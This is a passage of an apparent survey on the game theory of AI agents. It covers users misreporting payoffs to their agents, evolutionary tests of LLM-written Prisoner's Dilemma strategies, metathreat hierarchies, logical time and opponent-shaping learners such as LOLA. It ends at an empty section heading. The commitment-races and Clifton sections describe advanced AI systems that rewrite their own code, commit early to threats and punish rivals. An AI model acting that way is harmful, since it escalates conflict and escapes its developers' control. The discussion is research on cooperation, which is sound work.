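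### Users who misinform their own agents

Someone who uses a ready-made agent may have no say in its strategy but can decide what to tell it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give the example of advertisers who enter their details on a website, which then bids for them in thousands of auctions. In their model, each user reports payoffs, true or not, to an agent, the agents play many rounds, and each user receives their true payoff, averaged over the rounds. The agents minimise regret, which means in the long run each does about as well as the best single action would have done against the moves it faced.

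A user can sometimes gain by lying to their own agent, because a false report changes how the agent plays and the other agent adapts to that. Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of two firms that each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully, their agents produce 1/6 each and earn 1/36. If only one firm lies and reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent produces less, and the lying firm earns 1/32. In equilibrium both report 2/5, produce 1/5, and earn only 1/50. The users are then in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, although their customers get a lower price.

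False reports do not always make users worse off. In another of their games, one player has a dominant action but would do better if it could commit to the other one. Exaggerating how much it likes the dominated action brings it close to that commitment, and at the resulting near-equilibrium both users earn more than they would by telling the truth. In two-by-two games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, each user can gain by being the only one to lie, but if both lie optimally, they get the same payoffs as if both had told the truth.

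In the common Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by lying if the other reports truthfully. If Bob reports truthfully, his agent learns to defect whatever Ann's agent does, so Ann cannot get more than 1. Bob might instead pretend there is a penalty of 3 for defecting when the other agent cooperates, hoping that Ann will do the same and both agents will learn to cooperate. His agent then prefers to cooperate if Ann's cooperates more than half the time.

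Ann can exploit this by reporting a payoff of 99 for cooperating with a defector, 1 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The agents' average play then approaches an equilibrium in which hers cooperates half the time and his 99 per cent of the time. Her true payoff is about 3.97 per round and his is about 1.5. But if Bob goes back to reporting his true payoffs, his agent always defects, hers learns to cooperate with a defector, and he gets 5 while she gets 0. So although the agents adapt to each other, their users need some other way to make a cooperative report safe.

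### Strategies written by language models

Language models can also supply the candidates. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. One prompt described the game plainly, another disguised it as something like a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. For each model and prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o turned all the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

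With ChatGPT-4o and the plain wording, the choice of attitude is a coordination problem like the one in the ten-round matrix. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive agent averages 1.81 per round and a cooperative one 1.55. Against a cooperative opponent, an aggressive agent averages 2.09 and a cooperative one 3.00. With the other two wordings, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies do worse than its cooperative ones against every attitude, so a user would have no reason to choose the aggressive ones.

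Willis and colleagues then simulated competition between the attitudes in populations of twelve agents. In each step, every agent plays every other, and then a copy of one agent replaces another picked at random. Agents with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied. The simulation ends when all twelve share an attitude. For every match, each agent draws a new strategy from the 25 for its attitude, so selection can favor an attitude but not a particular strategy.

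In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive with the plain wording. "Mistakes" means each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Source of the strategies | Four of each attitude | Eight of twelve aggressive | Eight of twelve aggressive, with mistakes |
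|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |

The payoffs explain why ChatGPT-4o's result in the middle column is close to chance. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, all three attitudes earn an average payoff of 1.94 per round, so selection favours none of them at the start.

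Aggression did worse than chance in nearly every condition without mistakes, but the size of its disadvantage depended heavily on the wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the share of aggressive outcomes from an aggressive majority rose from 12 to 59 per cent. This rise is less alarming because the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00, which brought a population of them much closer to the payoff of full cooperation. Cooperative strategies still did better against every attitude, but by so little that chance decided most runs.

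Mistakes had a larger effect than the choice of model. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes hide aggression, since an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. The most aggressive result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised wording and mistakes, where 77 per cent of populations that began with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider matters more than the model's generation. The comparison between generations is imperfect because in the newer study each provider's own model wrote the programs. Studies also disagree about which providers' models cooperate most. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative, but in 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last. They used a donor game, in which agents give up resources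 to help others and rely on their reputations to get help from third parties. A follow-up by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, which Zúñiga Bolívar also describes, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. In that study strategies spread by cultural evolution, and nobody has yet established whether this or the larger population explains the difference.

These results also depend on the list of candidates. The aggressive strategies did poorly in a tournament against eleven standard programs written by people, but Willis and colleagues note that they might do better against other opponents. The matches were also so long that selection would barely favor defecting in the last round, the move that broke the cooperative equilibrium in the ten-round game. Defecting in the last of 1,000 rounds adds only 2 points to a score of about 3,000.

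### Replacing agents and signing contracts

In a payoff matrix, the choice of agent is final. If Ann can replace her agent during a match, she can send tit-for-tat and swap it for always-defect before round ten. If both developers can do this at any time, neither is committed to their first choice. They are then playing the ten-round game themselves, and backward induction leads to a payoff of 10 each.

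Replacing agents between matches has the opposite effect. Suppose the developers expect to play more ten-round matches and use grim trigger across them, each sending tit-for-tat until the other's agent defects first. A developer who cheats earns 32 in that match and 10 in each later one, instead of 30 in every match. Cooperation is an equilibrium if each match counts at least 1/11 as much as the one before, even with all eleven candidates available. But this is again an ordinary repeated game, with whole matches in place of rounds.

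A contract could achieve the same in a single match. If the penalty for sending anything other than tit-for-tat is more than 2, mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium again. If it is more than 3, tit-for-tat is the best choice whatever the other developer sends. But enforcing the contract requires knowing which agent each developer sent, and the record of play may not show it. For example, tit-for-tat and the last-round defector make the same moves against always-defect.

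Developers who cannot sign such a contract might give up options in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe "disarmament" games, in which players take turns removing some of their own strategies, and each checks that the other has done so before going further. With software, players could do this by committing lines of code that rule out particular behaviour. The steps should be ordered so that neither side ever gains by stopping halfway, and in general it is computationally hard to work out whether such an order exists.

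Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that advanced AI systems may be able to modify themselves or build successors, so the developer might not be the only one who can change the agent. He also considers sending a representative whose goals differ from one's own. In his example, the target of a threat loses 5 if it gives in, and 10 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The target therefore sends a representative that also cares about a surrogate goal, something of no value to the target. The threatener loses 2 by carrying out the original threat but only 1.9 by attacking the surrogate goal, so it threatens the surrogate goal instead. If the representative refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the target loses nothing, but it still loses 5 if the representative gives in. The plan works only if the threatener believes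 that the representative will act on its surrogate goal.

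## Hierarchies of threats and logical time, 2015 to 2021

A surrogate goal makes a threat less harmful. A player can also answer a threat with another threat, and back that one with a third. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) asked what happens if players can use only a fixed number of levels of such threats. Her post is an informal summary of an unfinished theory, and several of its main claims are unproven beliefs.

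### Threats without a top

Kosoy started from a weakness of programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program that cooperates 10 per cent of the time if the other program begins with the same text, and otherwise always defects. Each player then gets 1.29 on average. As with CliqueBot, neither can gain by submitting a different program, although both would get 3 if both always cooperated. The same holds for any other probability $p$ of cooperating, which gives each player an average of $1 + 3p - p^2$.

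Kosoy describes such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The lowest threat is to defect against anyone who does not cooperate exactly 10 per cent of the time. Each higher threat, or metathreat, is to defect against anyone who fails to make the threat below it. A threat is worth making only because a player who omits it would be punished under the threat above. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the top threat, because nobody would be punished for omitting it. Players would then have no reason to make the threat below it either, and so on down to the lowest, much as cooperation collapses under backward induction.

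### How each level settles

Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy consists of games in which the tower does have a top. Level zero is the base game. At level one, each player chooses a rule for replying to the other's action, with the help of $m$ coin flips. At each further level, a player chooses a rule for replying to the other's strategy from the level below. Ann's strategies at level $k+1$ are functions

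$$\pi : \Sigma_{B,k} \times \{0,1\}^m \to \Sigma_{A,k},$$

where $\Sigma_{A,k}$ and $\Sigma_{B,k}$ are the players' level-$k$ strategies.

Howard's players gain the ability to respond one after the other, which keeps their rules from contradicting each other. Kosoy lets both players respond at once and uses the coin flips to avoid contradictions. She allows a rule only if it has at least one reply that has some chance of occurring whatever the other player does. At level one, this excludes only two rules, exact matching and exact opposition.

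Close approximations to both are still allowed. With three coin flips, Ann can always cooperate with a cooperator and cooperate with a defector 1/8 of the time. Bob can do nearly the opposite, always cooperating with a defector and cooperating with a cooperator 1/8 of the time. To find the outcome, we imagine that they start from any pair of actions and keep replying to each other's last action. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. By standard results about Markov chains, Kosoy's restriction on the rules guarantees that the chain settles into the same long-run frequencies wherever it starts. Ann ends up cooperating 57 per cent of the time and Bob 50 per cent. The chain is only a way to calculate the outcome, and the players still play a single round.

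At higher levels, the chain runs over pairs of strategies from the level below. We draw one pair according to the chain's long-run frequencies, use it to run a new chain, and repeat this down the levels until we draw a pair of actions.

### Level one with three coin flips

The following table shows the payoffs for four level-one rules, with the row player's payoff first. A forgiving matcher is the rule Ann used above. A strict matcher cooperates with a cooperator 7/8 of the time and never with a defector.

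| | Forgiving matcher | Strict matcher | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving matcher | **3, 3** | 2.08, 2.42 | 3, 3 | 0.88, 1.50 |
| Strict matcher | 2.42, 2.08 | 1, 1 | 3.25, 2.63 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.63, 3.25 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 1.50, 0.88 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | **1, 1** |

Two forgiving matchers never leave mutual cooperation once the chain reaches it, and their occasional forgiveness ensures that it does, so both get 3. A constant defector meets cooperation 1/8 of the time and averages $5/8 + 7/8 = 1.5$. More generally, a player who ends up cooperating with probability $a$ against a forgiving matcher gets

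$$1.5 + 2.375a - 0.875a^2,$$

which keeps rising until it reaches 3 at $a = 1$. Neither of two forgiving matchers can therefore gain by changing to any other rule.

Two constant defectors are also in equilibrium, so Kosoy needed a reason to exclude them. A strict matcher does as well as a constant defector against someone who always defects, and better against a forgiving matcher. If Ann expects Bob to be a strict matcher, she can raise her payoff from 1 to 2.63 by always cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore fragile, even though it is a Nash equilibrium.

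The size of the payoffs matters here, whereas Howard's equilibria depend only on how the players rank the outcomes. Stuart Armstrong asked about this in a comment, and Kosoy replied that forgiving matchers are not in equilibrium if

$$u_{CC} < \frac{u_{CD} + u_{DC}}{2},$$

that is, if a player gets less from mutual cooperation than the average of cooperating alone and defecting alone. With the common payoffs, 3 exceeds 2.5, so cooperation survives. If defecting alone paid 7, the average would be 3.5, and both players would want to cooperate a little less.

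Kosoy's condition assumes many coin flips. Suppose Bob forgives a defector with probability $\varepsilon$, and Ann lowers her probability of cooperating from 1 to $1-x$, where $x$ is small. She gains $2x$ from defecting, but Bob's probability of cooperating falls by about $(1-\varepsilon)x$, which loses her $3(1-\varepsilon)x$. The change is unprofitable only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3. One coin flip makes $\varepsilon = 1/2$, which is too high, but two flips are enough.

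### An equilibrium based on entropy

To choose among equilibria, Kosoy borrowed from thermodynamics. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, each player uses strategy $s$ with probability

$$\mu(s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(s)]}{T}\right),$$

where the expected payoff takes the other player's randomising into account and $T$ is a temperature. Players choose almost at random at high temperatures and nearly always pick their best strategies at low ones. Equivalently, each player maximises expected payoff plus $T$ times the entropy of their own choice, a measure of how random it is. The zero-temperature equilibria are the limits of these equilibria as $T$ falls to zero. Standard theorems guarantee that at least one exists for every finite game, and also that every game has an outcome of Kosoy's hierarchy at every level.

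Kosoy also made claims that go beyond these theorems. She believed that, with enough coin flips, the only zero-temperature equilibrium at level one is for both players to use forgiving matchers, which would make mutual cooperation the unique level-one outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. She also asserted that every zero-temperature equilibrium passes the trembling-hand test, which requires that the strategies remain best replies when the other players have some small chance of making each possible mistake.

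A small game shows that this last assertion is false. Bob gets 1 for playing left and 0 for playing right. Ann gets 0 if she plays down and Bob plays right, and 1 otherwise. Playing up is never worse for Ann and sometimes better, so passing the test requires her to play up. At a temperature of 0.1, however, Bob plays right only about once in 22,000 times, and Ann plays up only 0.05 per cent more often than down. As the temperature falls, Bob's mistakes become rare so quickly that Ann's probabilities of playing up and down both approach one half.

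The same effect rules out the exact form of Kosoy's belief about level one. Players who always return cooperation get 3 against each other however often they forgive defection, so the forgiving rules are almost indistinguishable at low temperatures. Counting every assignment of replies to coin results separately, as Kosoy does, gives 255 such rules with three flips. On average they cooperate with a defector 50.2 per cent of the time, so a constant defector would get 3.01 against an even mixture of them. That is slightly more than the 3 they get from each other, so the mixture is not an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation might still emerge in the limit of many flips, but forgiving matchers alone cannot produce it.

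Paul Christiano had asked in a comment whether Kosoy's concept differs from proper equilibrium, an older refinement in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are much rarer. The two differ even at zero temperature, where Kosoy thought it plausible that they coincide, because Ann would always play up in a proper equilibrium of the game above. Proper equilibrium may still be the better tool for proving what Kosoy wanted.

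She left almost every question about the higher levels open, including whether the equilibria eventually stop changing as levels are added and whether they are ever guaranteed to be efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Brute force will not settle these questions. With three coin flips, level one has 65,534 rules, and the number of rules at level two has more than two million digits.

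### Where correlation enters

Kosoy also asked whether giving the players shared coin flips would change anything. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, later summarized her hierarchy in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* (2021) and argued that the hierarchy already correlates the players' actions in general, as if they could see the same random bits.

Two players with fixed level-one rules are an exception. Ann's current action depends on Bob's previous action, which depends on Ann's action before that, and so on. Bob's current action depends on the other half of the past actions, so the two current actions depend on separate coin flips and are independent.

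At level one, players' actions can become correlated if a player randomises between rules. Suppose Ann is equally likely to choose "always cooperate" or "always defect", and Bob is a forgiving matcher. Bob always cooperates if Ann chooses the first rule and cooperates 1/8 of the time if she chooses the second, so their actions tend to agree. At level two, even fixed rules can correlate actions, because they settle into a mixture of level-one rules. With three players, fixed level-one rules can do so too, since two players can both copy the third. Kosoy's formula gives each player a separate probability distribution, which leaves out this correlation, so for three or more players the formula and her Markov chain can give different results.

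### Leaders and followers

Diffractor also set out a different hierarchy, in which players take turns being a step ahead. Let $A$ be the set of Ann's actions and $B$ the set of Bob's. An arrow stands for a function, so $B \to A$ is a rule that gives Ann an action for each of Bob's.

| Level | Ann's strategy | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: acting | $A$ | Picks an action without looking at Bob |
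| 1: reacting | $B \to A$ | Sees Bob's action and replies to it |
| 2: planning | $(A \to B) \to A$ | Sees how Bob reacts and picks an action accordingly |
| 3: setting incentives | $((B \to A) \to B) \to (B \to A)$ | Sees how Bob plans and picks a way of reacting that steers him |

The pattern continues with $A_{n+2} = B_{n+1} \to A_n$, where the subscripts are levels.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Bob plans, Ann can set incentives for him by committing to match his move, and both get 3. This works as in the three-step version of Howard's metagame, except that Ann now examines how Bob plans before she publishes her rule.

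Ann can use the same ability to blackmail Bob by threatening sabotage, as her program did in the game with readable source code. If Bob plans, he will again give in. At level four, Bob would see how Ann sets incentives and choose to plan in a way that ignores such threats, so she would have no reason to make them. Diffractor notes that people reach this level naturally when they decide not to be the kind of person who gives in.

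If one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies always reduce to a pair of actions. The higher player's strategy takes in the lower player's and returns something two levels below itself. The lower player's strategy then takes that in, and the process repeats until only actions are left. Two players at the same level have no such procedure. If Ann and Bob both plan, each needs to see how the other reacts, but neither has a fixed way of reacting. Kosoy's hierarchy avoids this problem because each player's rule takes in a strategy and returns one from the same level, so the players can keep applying their rules in turn until the strategies stop changing.

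Giving both players a plan as well as a way of reacting does not fix Diffractor's hierarchy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose both drivers react by making their best reply. If we apply Ann's plan to Bob's reactions, she goes straight and he swerves, but applying Bob's plan to Ann's reactions gives the reverse. Nothing in the hierarchy determines which calculation to use. Adding a third player causes trouble even if one player is a level above the other two, because those two still face each other as equals once the leader's strategy is fixed.

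### Commitment races

When neither driver has been assigned the role of leader, both have a reason to claim it. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window forces the other to swerve, provided the other still can. If both do it at once, they crash. An agent might try to work out its opponent's level and play one level higher, but if two copies of that agent played each other, neither would ever finish working out the other's level.

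*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalised this into a warning about advanced AI. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how the available options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake. It therefore gains by committing before the others do. "Before" refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, which may differ from the order in clock time. An agent that commits first by the clock can still lose if it had already predicted the other's later commitment and adapted to it.

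Agents would be better off collectively if they learned about each other before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, while it still knows little. Kokotajlo worried that two AI systems might each decide early to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and discover only when they meet that they have different ideas of fairness.

His example uses two standard solutions to bargaining problems. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide ten units of computing time, of which Bob can use at most five, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them five units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 6⅔ and Bob 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Ann has committed to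 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11⅔ units, and each regards the other as a bully.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see it. People do make fewer devastating threats than his argument might suggest, but software can bind itself by changing its code, and an AI system that knows of no other powerful agents may not care about its reputation. He called his claims strong but weakly held, and was not certain that the problem is large. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several popular arguments for that view unconvincing and overconfident.

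A remedy would have to do more than let the two drivers withdraw their commitments. Suppose every commitment stayed provisional for a minute, so that each driver could see the other's and withdraw their own. They would avoid an accidental crash, but each would want the other to withdraw, and the race would move to the end of the minute.

### Fixed points between equals

Nisan (2021), in *My take on higher-order game theory*, tried to construct a well-defined game between equals. This is not the Nisan who studied misinformed agents with Kolumbus. Oliva's *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025) uses the same name for a separate branch of mathematics, in which a player's goal, such as the maximum or minimum in noughts and crosses, is a function that takes another function as input.

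In Nisan's version, an agent of order zero is an action. An agent of order $n+1$ takes in a probability distribution over agents of order $n$, which is its belief about the other player, and returns another such distribution:

$$A_{n+1} = [\Delta A_n \to \Delta A_n].$$

Two agents $a$ and $b$ of order $n+1$ play as follows:

1. Find distributions $c$ and $d$ over agents of order $n$ such that $c = a(d)$ and $d = b(c)$.
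2. Draw one agent of order $n$ from each distribution.
3. Repeat with the new agents until only actions remain.

The pair $(c, d)$ is a fixed point, at which each agent's belief about the other is correct. If there are several fixed points, Nisan takes the worst one for the player whose payoff we are calculating, so the result is a lower bound.

This choice can greatly affect the payoffs. Two exact matchers, which Kosoy excludes, are consistent with any shared probability $p$ of cooperating. The lower bound assigns them $p = 0$ and a payoff of 1 each, although $p = 1$ would give them 3. A commenter suggested choosing the fixed point with the highest entropy, which would make all four pairs of actions equally likely and give each matcher 2.25.

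Nisan's best-known example has a player exploit an opponent who makes a best reply to its rule. Ann commits to cooperating with 0.51 times the probability that Bob cooperates. If he cooperates with probability $b$, his payoff is

$$3(0.51b^2) + 5(0.51b)(1-b) + (1-0.51b)(1-b) = 1 + 1.04b - 0.51b^2.$$

This is still rising slightly when $b$ reaches 1, so Bob always cooperates and gets 1.53. Ann cooperates 51 per cent of the time and gets $0.51 \times 3 + 0.49 \times 5 = 3.98$.

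The factor $r$ has to be at least 1/2, because the slope of Bob's payoff at full cooperation is $2r - 1$, and with a smaller factor he would hold back some of his cooperation. Ann could take even more with a rule that punishes small shortfalls harder. Bob will accept anything above the 1 he can guarantee himself, so her limit is 4⅓, the same as for a patient player in the repeated game.

If Bob makes the same commitment as Ann, each cooperates with a probability 0.51 times the other's. This is possible only if both probabilities are zero, so both defect and each gets a payoff of 1. We can use the fixed point to work out what happens when equals meet, which we could not do with Diffractor's hierarchy, but the players can still race for the better position.

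Much of the mathematics is also missing. Nisan had not settled which spaces of probability distributions to use, or shown that suitable fixed points always exist in them. A strategic agent of high order would have to compute fixed points itself, and he was unsure whether it could do this continuously, so that a slight change in its beliefs would not make its answer jump. The computation might need a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. He hoped that the hierarchy would end at an infinite order, where an agent takes in beliefs about agents of its own kind, but this depends on the missing details. He also planned to construct a second-order agent that makes the best reply to every first-order agent and reaches an efficient outcome against its own copy.

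### Logical time

Players who reason about each other need some basis for their predictions. Demski (2018) argued in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* that this basis makes every game a repeated one.

He started from an informal notion he called logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, works out that the move would lose, and makes a different one. The real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game is earlier in logical time, even though it never took place. An agent that predicts another is trying to be later in logical time than that agent. Being earlier can be better, as in Chicken, where the other driver then has to adapt.

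Now suppose Ann and Bob play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. To predict Bob, Ann looks at similar games that are small enough for her to work out, including the same game between versions of the players who have had less time to think. She can treat these games as earlier rounds and play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the version of Bob with less time to think cooperated. Bob can do the same. Demski concluded that agents who are aware of logical time can cooperate in a single round.

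One example is FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that one standard way of calculating what such programs do resembles a repeated game. In each step of the calculation, "provable" means "true in every earlier step". Nothing has been false at the start, so FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, then defects forever, which is the strategy known as grim trigger. The program's final move is the one on which the calculation settles, and only that move earns a payoff. A player therefore gains nothing from defecting early and needs no patience, unlike in a real repeated game.

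But imagined rounds do not guarantee cooperation. Demski discusses agents based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. These agents learn to predict each other from similar past decisions, yet each considers only the payoff of its present decision. They converge, more or less, on correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. The imagined rounds help only if an agent chooses a policy that its smaller copies also follow. Then, if it defects now, its copies have defected too, and its opponent has already seen them do so.

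Even then, the folk theorem again allows too many equilibria. Demski described the result as turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is possible but the players still have to arrive at it. He doubted that they could do so without learning from experience, real or imagined. This is a problem for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance, without first taking its observations into account. Two updateless agents would each try to settle their policy before the other does. Each extra level makes the decision more complicated and leaves less time to make it, so the agents end up in a commitment race in which the least informed decision comes first.

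### Whether anything lies above repetition

Demski argued that players who want to learn the best strategy for a repeated game cannot move up a level by playing the whole game many times, because this only makes the repeated game longer: "there is no further level!" Making the other player forget everything between repetitions does not help. The game doesn't start afresh if the learner remembers earlier repetitions, and the learner cannot learn if it forgets them too.

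He took the underlying difficulty from Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*. Their example is a game in which the row player gets 1 more from "down" than from "up", whatever the column player does. If the row player keeps choosing down, the column player learns to choose left, and the row player gets 2. If it keeps choosing up, the column player learns to choose right, and the row player gets 3. The row player does better by choosing the inferior action because its choices also teach the column player, so learning and teaching are inseparable when both sides adapt.

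Many researchers nevertheless used repeated play to find equilibria of the single-round game. Shoham and colleagues thought that convergence to such an equilibrium was not a well-motivated goal in itself. Agents that minimise regret, for example, learn to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because they treat the other player's moves as given and ignore the possibility that the other player will return cooperation. The article separates five aims that researchers had conflated: computing equilibria, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a team of cooperating machines, and designing one agent that earns a high reward among other learners. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised this account of the open issues but argued that game theory is not a useful framework for all of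 multi-agent learning.

Commenters on Demski's post tried to find a level he had missed. One, migueltorrescosta, proposed that players could update their estimates between games without letting their strategies refer to past games. Demski answered that the learning method can then contain the strategy. A learner in Chicken could test whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and keep going straight if it does. Another, dranorter, suggested that players might limit their memories in many different ways, which would make it harder to distinguish one repeated game from a series of games.

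dranorter also questioned whether two agents would have reason to imagine the same earlier games. This is a serious difficulty for cooperation in a single round. If Ann predicts Bob from a version of the game with less time to think, while Bob predicts Ann from a game with different payoffs, neither is replying to a move in the other's history. Two players in a real repeated game share their past automatically.

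JenniferRM proposed a player who imagines many versions of the repeated game, each starting from a different simple hunch about how to play. The player then adopts the hunch that does best and sticks to it. She compared this to choosing tit-for-tat because it wins tournaments, or to watching martial arts contests before deciding which style to learn. She also mentioned Core War, a contest between computer programs in which each programmer's only move is choosing a program.

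Her examples are deployment games, and they show the limit of Demski's claim. If the programmers can watch the results and submit new programs, they are playing a longer repeated game, as he says. But if each must choose a program permanently, that choice is a single move one level above the repeated game, and the ability to commit separates the two levels. Agents that keep learning are between these cases, because each episode changes them without committing them permanently. Experiments in which one agent shapes another's learning test his claim in practice.

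## Agents that shape how others learn, 2018 to 2022

The simplest agent that keeps learning is a naive learner, which adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff while treating the other player's strategy as fixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners usually end up defecting, as do agents that minimise regret. An agent can instead act to steer the other player's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping.

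### Why naive learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the numbers that set these probabilities for Ann and Bob, and let $V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ be Ann's expected total payoff. A naive Ann repeatedly makes the update

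$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_A} V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A$ is the direction in which a small change to her strategy would raise her payoff fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

In these experiments, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −2, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Pairs of naive learners finished with an average of −1.98 per round over 50 runs. Heavy discounting of future payoffs does not explain this result, because the discount factor was 0.96 and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in this game at 0.5 or above.

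We can see what goes wrong in a smaller example with the common payoffs. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability $b$ in every round. Ann cooperates with probability $r$ if he cooperated in the previous round, and defects if he defected. Over a long game they average

$$V_A = 1 + 4b - rb - rb^2, \qquad V_B = 1 + (4r-1)b - rb^2.$$

If both start at 1/2, Bob's payoff rises with $b$ at a rate of 0.5, so he begins to cooperate more. Ann's payoff falls with $r$ at a rate of 0.75, because returning cooperation only lowers her payoff if Bob's strategy stays fixed. She therefore returns it less and less often. Eventually cooperating no longer raises Bob's payoff, and both defect.

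### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA after the initials of their title, has Ann maximise her payoff after Bob's next learning step. She assumes that he is a naive learner who will change his strategy by $\eta\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B$, where $\eta$ is his step size. Her update becomes

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_A} V_A + \alpha\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B.$$

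The first added term is the naive step. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A$ measures how much Ann would gain from each change in Bob's strategy, and $\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B$ measures how a change in her strategy would alter what he learns. Their product moves her towards strategies that give Bob an incentive to change in ways that help her.

In the small example, Ann gains at a rate of 3 if Bob cooperates more, and Bob's incentive to cooperate rises at a rate of 3 if she returns cooperation more often. Her slope is now $-0.75 + 9\eta$ instead of −0.75. She therefore learns to return cooperation if she thinks Bob's steps are larger than 1/12, and behaves like a naive learner if she thinks they are smaller.

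The formula omits the effect of Bob's step on how much Ann gains or loses directly by changing her own strategy. In this example, including that effect would lower her slope by $\eta$. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term to concentrate on shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) later restored it to make learning more stable.

Two LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, close to full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the average payoff fell to −1.17. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in AI, the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

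Even one LOLA agent raises the payoffs of both sides. In a separate comparison, two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. If we treat the choice of learning method as a deployment game, LOLA does better than naive learning whichever of the two the other side uses. In Foerster and colleagues' tournament against four older learning methods, LOLA also had the highest average payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

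They then tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins of both colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents could no longer see each other's parameters and had to infer them from play.

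### When both agents use LOLA

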